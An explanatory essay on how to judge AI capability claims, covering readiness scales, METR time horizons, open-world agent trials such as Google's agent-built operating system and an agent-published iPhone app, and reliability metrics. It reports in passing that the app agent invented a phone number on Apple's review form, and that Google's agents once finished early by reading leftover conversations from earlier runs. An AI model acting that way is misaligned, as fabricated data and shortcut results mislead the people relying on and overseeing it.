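# How to judge whether claimed AI capabilities are practical, affordable and sustainable

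## What is judged when an AI capability is claimed

An AI capability claim is a statement that a particular AI system can do a particular task, such as translating a contract or writing a working program. Companies make such claims when they launch products, and researchers make them when they publish test results. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rest on measurements of AI capabilities. A system that does a task once in a demonstration may still succeed too rarely or cost too much to be useful. Analysts therefore ask several separate questions about each claim.

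In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that a team of its AI agents had built a working operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, for $916.92. At least six questions remain open. Did the agents do what Google reported? How often would they succeed if someone ran them again? Would they do as well on a real job, with old code and a customer whose requirements keep changing? What does one good result cost, including failed attempts and checking? Can the price last, along with the supply of electricity, chips and investment behind it? And can anyone use such a system with the staff they have and under the rules that apply to them? The answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others. For example, an accurate account of a single run doesn't show how often the agents fail, and a low price may last only as long as the supplier is willing to lose money.

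### The parts of a claim

Most current claims concern language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and commands. *Training* creates the model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. *Inference* is running the trained model to get output. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, while inference costs money with every use. Models read and write in *tokens*, small units of text that are often a word or part of a word, and suppliers usually bill by the token. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks, usually marked automatically, on which developers compare their models.

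An *agent* is a model that acts in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. It needs a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in a commentary on Google's announcement, give the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models work as coding agents. The scaffold can change the result. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and new setups. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old setup, which METR took as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. So the "system" in a capability claim is a model together with a scaffold, and the model's name alone does not identify it.

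A complete claim specifies the system, the task, the standard of success, the budget and the human help allowed. An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows why each matters. They gave an agent the job of writing a simple iPhone app and getting it published in Apple's App Store. The system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. The standard was publication, and the agent met it with a breathing-exercise app that Apple approved after ten days. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had.

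The verdict may change if any of the five parts changes. If the standard had been an app without visible defects, the agent would have failed, because the sound switch did nothing and the picture in the store had formatting errors. A claim that an agent can do this with no help at all would have been false. The researchers also helped before the run, spending about eight hours setting up the computer and the accounts. With a budget of $100, the agent would have run out of money while waiting for Apple, at least in that configuration, although Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could cut the cost tenfold.

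Announcements probably leave out the budget most often, and it matters more for AI than for most machines. On many real tasks, an agent gets further when more money is spent on it, so whether it can do the task has no definite answer unless the budget is specified.

### Possible, demonstrated, practical, sustainable

Even a complete claim can be a claim of four different strengths, and public argument often runs them together.

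A capability is *possible in principle* if nothing known about computers or the task rules it out. An argument can establish this without an experiment. A capability is *demonstrated* if a system has done the task at least once under recorded conditions. It is *practical* if the system succeeds often enough, on the work as it actually arrives, at a total cost that compares well with other ways of getting the work done. It is *sustainable* if that arrangement can continue for years at the scale people want. Each claim implies the ones before it but not the ones after it.

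The step from a demonstrated capability to a practical one causes the most trouble. Kapoor and colleagues favour long one-off trials of agents, but they say that success under favourable conditions shows the upper limit of what a system can do, not its practical reliability. If the chance of success is low, a buyer can learn very little from one success about how the next attempt will go. Kapoor and colleagues still think such trials are worth running, because what is possible today only with effort and luck may soon be common, and institutions need time to prepare. A policymaker who wants early warning and a manager who wants a dependable supplier can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same demonstration.

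"Sustainable" itself has three senses, which can come apart:

- *Financial*: the revenue from a service covers the cost of supplying it, including the cost of developing the next model, or investors remain willing to cover the difference.
- *Physical*: there are enough chips, data centres and electricity to meet demand.
- *Environmental*: the emissions, water use and other burdens stay within limits that society accepts.

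Affordability and sustainability are separate, since a profitable service may run on coal power and one with a small footprint may lose money on every customer. Scale affects both, as well as practicality. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put the company's use at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about seven times as many as a year earlier. A task that uses very little electricity when one person tries it can use a great deal at that scale.

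### Technology readiness levels

Engineers had a scale for how close an idea was to becoming a dependable machine long before language models. According to the Niskanen Center (2026), an American think tank, NASA created the technology readiness levels in the 1970s and other agencies later adopted them. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a short white paper for NASA, sets out the nine levels. They differ mainly in where the technology has worked, first in a laboratory, then in conditions resembling the real ones, and then in space. One of the paper's examples of level 9, the highest, is a new artificial intelligence tool in mission control.

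In *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the scale to AI, replacing space with "operational environment". They kept the standard levels and explained them through examples such as machine translation and self-driving cars. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) went further and stated what evidence an AI project should show at each level.

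| Level | NASA's scale, after Mankins | Evidence for an AI system, after Vasquez and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Observation of basic principles | Principles on paper, no experiment yet |
| 2 | Idea for an application | Exploratory runs on toy or synthetic data |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Tests on public benchmarks or simulated data, with comparisons |
| 4 | Test of components in the laboratory | Model, data supply and interfaces working together in a controlled setting |
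| 5 | Test of components in a relevant environment | Tests on real data from the intended use |
| 6 | Prototype in a relevant environment | Model working inside a larger workflow, before people outside the research team |
| 7 | Prototype in space | Pilot or field trial in the place of use |
| 8 | Complete system, qualified for flight | Checks against every requirement, with certification in regulated fields |
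| 9 | Success in real missions | Sustained operation, with monitoring for decline and a way to retrain |

On this reading a benchmark score, however high, supports level 3 and no more. That is a useful discipline.

The original ladder does not measure generality, the range of tasks and conditions a system is supposed to handle. A driverless train may be ready for an underground line and far from ready for the general railway network, so "driverless trains" has no single level. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore plotted readiness against generality, and in 2022 they found the top levels only among narrow systems. Vasquez and colleagues add a rule that a project claiming broad scope, with evidence for only a narrow part of it, gets the level that evidence supports for the broad claim, which is usually lower. Systems have become far more general since 2022, so the old ratings are out of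 date, but the rule does not depend on them.

The readiness levels also omit the cost of using a technology. Mankins attached a cost to reaching each level, with level 8 typically the most expensive, but gave no figure for using the technology afterwards. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a later table with separate descriptions for software, has the same gap, because its test for completing level 9 is a documented result from a mission, at any price. This is reasonable for an agency that builds one spacecraft for one mission, but it is a serious gap for a firm deciding whether to hand over ten thousand invoices a month to an AI system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explicitly exclude regulatory delay, social acceptance and the financial cost of deployment from their scope. None of the nine levels specifies a success rate either.

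Other scales fill some of these gaps. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels (ARL) Framework* scores a technology on 17 further dimensions in four groups: whether it does what the market needs at a price customers will pay, whether the market will accept it, whether the inputs for producing it are available, and whether society will permit it. The department designed it for commercialising new technologies in general, not AI in particular. In defence, according to a summary by Vasquez and colleagues, Browne and colleagues built a scale that also counts governance, data and the readiness of the people involved. Commercially mature systems at level 9 of the older scale could score as low as 1 on this one.

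### The time horizon

A readiness level also doesn't measure how hard a task a system can manage. The best-known attempt to measure that is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed it at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool much faster. Skilled professionals tried most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The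 length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts do not distort much. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success p is

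p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where the fit chooses h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate, in the form that METR (2026) uses:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An AI system's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. OpenAI's o3, a frontier model of 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so with a factor of five its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes. The curve relating success to task length falls gradually, and still gives o3 a chance of about 22% on an eight-hour task.

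METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks of roughly two hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. The people used for comparison are also new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, two hours of contractor time is 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the code.

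The measurement of time horizons is weakest for long tasks, which is where frontier models now are. The version that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of them at eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. It estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The choice of tasks also affects the trend, since the doubling time after 2023 was 131 days with the new set instead of 165. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on this set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model, and it still seems right to rely more on the slope.

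People who make *singularity-style forecasts*, which hold that AI will speed up its own improvement until change becomes extremely fast, are interested in the slope. The technology writer Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that well-known forecasts of this kind often build on METR's data. But to speed up its own development, AI has to do real research reliably, at a price laboratories can pay many times over, and with enough chips and electricity to keep going. These forecasts therefore depend on practical and sustainable capability as well as on a rising test score.

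## When a demonstration counts as evidence

Much of the public evidence about AI agents on large projects comes from single runs, described by the people who ran them. One success, such as building a working compiler, refutes the claim that agents can't do the task. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed, especially when outsiders don't know how many tries there were. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts, so a company could describe a success accurately without revealing that the agent usually fails.

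### Why researchers look beyond benchmarks

A benchmark avoids this problem by averaging results over many tasks. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks still both overstate and understate ability. They overstate it because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for. For example, Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also used to train them. Test questions also leak into training data, and real jobs involve vague instructions and surprises that tests leave out.

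Benchmarks understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a website's rate limit or a CAPTCHA. They also leave out large tasks, because a $20,000 task is too expensive to run hundreds of times. And people who want early warning need to know the best that agents can do with plenty of money and some help, which an average doesn't show.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding *open-world evaluations*, which are long, realistic tasks that researchers give to an AI system once or a few times and judge by closely reading what it did. An evaluation typically includes very few tasks, each of which would take a person days or weeks and involves live users or services. People may step in when the system meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. Researchers study the logs of the system's actions instead of relying on a score. None of these features is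 essential. For example, Kapoor and colleagues count Anthropic's compiler project, even though it ran in a sealed environment.

Open-world evaluations are poor at ranking models because other researchers can't easily repeat a run, and two runs of the same model may differ more than runs of two different models. An agent with internet access may also have looked up the answer. If people helped, it can be hard to tell which parts of the work the agent did.

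Disclosure can't remove these weaknesses, but it lets outsiders judge how much they matter. Kapoor and colleagues ask experimenters to do six things:

- State which ability the run measures and what would follow from success.
- Record when, why and how people stepped in.
- Analyse the logs and publish them.
- Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent.
- Hold dry runs, or rehearsals, to find faults in the setup.
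- Report the cost.

Almost every earlier open-world evaluation the researchers surveyed lacked at least one important item, such as public logs or a record of human help. Their own app experiment shows why logs matter. Apple's review form asked for a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app, and the researchers discovered the fake number only when they read the logs.

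### Google's operating system

Google's operating system is a good example because the company disclosed some things precisely and others hardly at all. The project used 93 subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs) and 15,314 calls to the model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The resulting system could run the video game Doom. Google acknowledged that the system lacked many parts of a modern operating system, including floating-point arithmetic and hardware acceleration, and that the code fell short of what veteran developers would write.

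Rabanser and colleagues first object to the claim that all this came from a single prompt. Google also wrote that its prompts ran to many thousands of lines, and the researchers ask how specific those lines were and how many attempts it took to write them. Google's wording is ambiguous, but it mentions the length when describing its team of agents, which had seven roles, including a coder, a critic and an auditor that checked for cheating. The thousands of lines were therefore probably standing instructions for the team, with a short request on top. The objection would still apply, since people had to write the instructions and may have fitted them to this one job. Google did offer the same team setup to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, so outsiders can at least try it on other work.

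It is also unclear how much human help the agents received. Google reported no additional guidance or corrections in the final run, but did not define either term. Its software automatically stopped and restarted agents that got stuck. Rabanser and colleagues point out that Google did not say whether staff also restarted, approved or fixed anything, or how many retries the project needed. In one earlier attempt, the agents finished suspiciously fast because they were reading conversations left over from past runs. Google then added safeguards and started again.

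The agents may also have copied the operating system's code. Simple operating systems are a common student project, and many are available online. Google raised this concern itself and responded by having the agents build a small version of AlphaZero, a program that masters board games by playing against itself. Success on that task doesn't show where the operating system's code came from. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a comparison with public code or a search of the logs. They add that even without direct copying, building a simple operating system may be easy for a model because it learned the usual patterns in training.

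The most serious objection is that Google released a short video but not the full prompt, the code or the logs. With those, outsiders could have investigated the copying and the human help themselves.

Rabanser and colleagues credit Google with publishing an exact price and token count, which many experimenters had not done. They also accept that the project adds to the evidence that agent teams can work for a very long time on certain tasks without getting stuck. That seems fair, though mainly because better-documented projects support the same conclusion. The published price, $916.92, is what the tokens would cost a customer at list prices. Google did not present it as covering the earlier attempts or the staff time spent on the scaffold.

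### A compiler, a browser and an app

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After two weeks they had 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The agents had no internet access, so they could not copy code from the web during the run, but they could still have recalled code from their training.

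Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his own effort into the tests and feedback around them. At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux. He then built a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one, so that each agent could look for a different fault. This was a large contribution, and it depended on having a finished compiler to compare against, whereas few projects have a finished version of what they are trying to build.

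Anthropic published the code, and outside opinion was divided. An early complaint was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the simplest program a beginner writes. But Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Kapoor and colleagues attribute such disagreements to a lack of clarity about what a demonstration is meant to show. The project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for weeks on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that they produce software fit for everyday use. Carlini himself wrote that programs built with the new compiler ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.

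A project in which people help only at the setup stage can still involve a good deal of trial and error. In January 2026 Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a week to build a web browser. They wrote more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for real use. In an earlier attempt with no hierarchy among the agents, only two or three had done effective work.

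The iPhone app was the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project Kapoor and colleagues set up to run open-world evaluations regularly.

| Project | Reported cost | Human help | What outsiders could examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's operating system | $916.92 at list prices; 2.6 billion tokens | Long instructions for the agent team; help during the run undefined | A short video |
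| Anthropic's C compiler | Just under $20,000 | Tests and scaffold, improved during the project | The code, which users and an expert tried or reviewed |
| Cursor's browser | About 3 billion tokens, or $10,000 to $50,000 | Setup | The code, which one user could not build because of 32 errors |
| CRUX's iPhone app | About $991, plus $50 for setup | Eight hours of setup; five interventions, one of them avoidable | The app and the full logs |

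Google and Cursor used similar numbers of tokens, but Cursor's cost was at least ten times as high. Token counts are a poor measure of cost because prices vary by model and type of token. Only 339 million of Google's 2.6 billion tokens were new input, and the rest were output, reasoning and cached input.

Both prices quoted for the app are correct. Building and submitting it cost $25 and took the agent 45 minutes, while the whole run cost about $991. The difference comes from checking for Apple's reply every five minutes. Kapoor and colleagues explain in their longer essay that the scaffold's default was every 30 minutes and that the shorter interval raised the bill considerably. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the old rate, ten days of waiting would have cost more than $8,000.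 The $25 figure is the better guide for someone planning to submit thousands of apps and check on them rarely. Neither figure includes the eight hours of setup, which a spammer would need to do only once.

### When the agents fail

A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the agent may have lacked the right tools, money or time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a later CRUX experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the main research questions from two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for renting processors. The papers' authors then marked the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

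Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, had managed all the engineering. They repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests on weak data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer in the scaffold never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

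Lack of money doesn't explain these failures, since both agents spent less than half of the $3,000. To test whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent failed in much the same way, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, so a larger budget might have helped it. The agents' engineering success was a surprise. When the researchers asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get caught in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

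The evidence that agents can do this engineering is stronger than the evidence that they can't do open-ended research, which comes from only two questions. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team think runaway AI progress is unlikely, and they warn that this view could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and newer models have appeared since. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a short summary by two of the researchers, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs, which helps explain why such studies are small.

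### Computer-checked mathematics

In mathematics, a single success comes closest to being enough evidence. In a *formal proof*, every step is written in a language that a computer can check. If the proof passes, its correctness doesn't depend on how many attempts failed, who helped or what the agents copied.

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof. A team of Claude agents wrote it in Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs. According to Anthropic's technical report, the work took eleven days, and people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, according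 to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the software that organised the work. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs.

A computer check still depends on the right theorem, acceptable starting assumptions (axioms) and a sound checker. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean that let the company produce a false proof of the theorem in a few lines. Lean's ordinary way of evaluating an expression and its faster one, native evaluation, gave different results for the same piece of text. This produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's developers fixed part of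 the fault within about three hours and the rest within five days. The false proof needed native evaluation, which adds an axiom, so the bug could not have helped a proof that uses only the standard three.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct, but its cost and wider usefulness have to be judged separately. The agents produced about six billion output tokens with an internal model that has no public price. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, the output alone would cost about $150,000. The result's value is also limited in one respect, because mathematicians already accepted Wiles's proof.

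A formal proof can be more useful when the human proof is too long to check easily. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to Scientific American, the full human proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

When Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, they could follow a proof that people had already worked out and use Lean to find exactly which steps failed. The agents in the CRUX research experiment, which failed to write an acceptable conference paper that same summer, had neither advantage. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although the models were different too. Success with a formal proof is good evidence about other work that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about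 work that needs a person's judgement.

### Reading a company's announcement

Companies can disclose far more than Google did. When Anthropic announced a mathematical result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function in the summer of 2026, it released the paper, a formal version and detailed transcripts. It even mentioned that Claude had needed some encouraging prompts. For announcements that include less, these questions cover most of what can go wrong:

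- Can people outside the company use the product and read the code and logs?
- How many attempts came before this one, and what did the company change between them?
- What did people write or build beforehand, and when did they step in during the run?
- Could the agents have found a solution online, in their training data or in files from an earlier run?
- Who judged the result a success, and by what test?
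- Does the price include failed attempts, waiting, checking and staff time?
- How closely does the task resemble the work a buyer has in mind, and would that work come with an equally good test?

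## How reliable a capability must be

A system that has succeeded once, even if the success is fully documented, may fail on the next attempt. *Reliability* is how consistently a system does a job properly in the conditions where it will be used, without causing serious damage when it fails. It differs from average accuracy, which is the share of attempts that succeed, and from peak ability, which is the best a system can do given several tries.

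Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of their attempts at 100 tasks. Agent A always completes the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task. If each agent tries every task five times, B will complete about 99 tasks at least once, but only about 8 of them all five times. For A, both numbers are 60. A's owner can learn which tasks to give it, but B's owner has to check every result. Researchers call the share of tasks completed at least once in k tries pass@k, and the share completed in all k tries pass^k.

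### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have long treated reliability as several properties instead of one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew four dimensions for AI agents from that tradition:

- *Consistency*: the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
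- *Robustness*: it keeps working when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- *Safety*: it rarely breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and does little harm when it does.

The researchers split these into twelve measures that are meant to be independent of accuracy. For example, if an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A above would score 1 and agent B would score 0.04. Each robustness score is accuracy under difficult conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, so an agent with low accuracy can still score well if difficult conditions don't reduce it further.

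The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from the benchmarks GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant with web access, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

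Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Agents broke rules much less often than before, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

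The results on predictability were mixed. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them has perfect *calibration*, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures. That requires *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence on the successes than on the failures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Poor discrimination may be the most expensive weakness for a business, because people could check only the doubtful cases if agents flagged them reliably.

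Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and stronger models have appeared since, so the slow progress they found may not hold for other kinds of work or for the latest models.

### A constant rate of failure

An agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task. Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple model of this effect in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to do it.

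Let r be the chance that the agent gets through one such minute without a fatal error. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

S(t) = r^t

The 50% horizon T is the length at which this chance is one half, so r^T = 1/2 and r = 2^(−1/T). Substituting for r gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the law of radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. To find the horizon at any other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

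t = T × log₂(1/p)

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T | Horizon if T is 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 1 minute |

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. We would expect this if a long task is a chain of steps and a failure at any step ruins the whole task, which suggests that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. The rule gives an exponential curve with one adjustable number. Ord found that it fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, which has two.

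### What the measured horizons suggest

The model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, so the ratio of the two is a quick test of the model. Ord had figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first published results for Opus 4.5.

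| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

A constant failure rate would have given Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times METR's estimate. But the figures for single models are very uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Still, all four ratios are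 below 0.32.

The evidence for the newest models is less direct. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about four hours. With a constant failure rate, it would be thirteen hours.

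Internal OpenAI data also suggest a low ratio. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate per hour of task length, doubling the length would have cut 46% to about 21%. Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to the two figures gives a ratio of roughly 0.12. Two points are weak evidence, but the result is close to the ratios for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

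A low ratio means that success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer than Ord's model predicts. For a given 50% horizon, agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than the model predicts, possibly because the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this explanation by fitting a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The risk is constant if k is 1 and declines if k is lower. The values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the value for METR's human testers was about 0.37. In February 2026 these results persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant risk, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

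The same gradual curve can appear when the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that a time-horizon curve like METR's can never rule out a risk that rises during a task.

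If an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task, two runs of the task both succeed as often as a single run of a task twice as long. Four runs should then all succeed half the time at a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, or at an even shorter length if the risk declines. In METR's data, the ordinary horizon is only about 2.3 times the four-run length, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. Zhao also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

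Zhao concludes that there is no evidence that the risk declines, though this rests on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. The results would fit a risk that rises as errors accumulate. They would also fit a simpler explanation, which seems more likely: an agent can do some tasks of a given length but not others. OpenAI's agents, for instance, succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the simpler explanation is right, a firm gains more by finding out which tasks suit an agent than by keeping tasks short.

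The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between METR's high agreement across runs and the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured. METR's tasks differ so much in length that many are far too easy or far too hard for any given agent, and its results on those hardly vary from run to run.

### Nines of reliability

Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten.

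Raising a system's success rate from 95% to 99.9% adds only 4.9 percentage points, but it reduces failures from 50 per thousand tasks to one. Raising it from 40% to 60% adds 20 points and reduces failures from 600 to 400. If a firm gives an agent ten thousand invoices a month, an agent with a 95% success rate gets 500 wrong, and someone has to check them all because nobody knows which ones are wrong. At 99.9% it gets 10 wrong, and the firm may be content to check a sample. The gap widens when a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, since 95% per step gives a 36% chance of completing the task and 99.9% gives 98%. At either 40% or 60% per step, the task almost never succeeds.

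When a person reviews every result anyway, however, raising reliability from 40% to 60% helps more than raising it from 95% to 99.9%. The first adds 20 usable drafts per hundred, and the second adds about five.

The reliability a job needs also depends on how much damage a failure can do. An error that deletes a database can stop a business, so it must be rarer than one that only spoils a report's formatting. Rabanser and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

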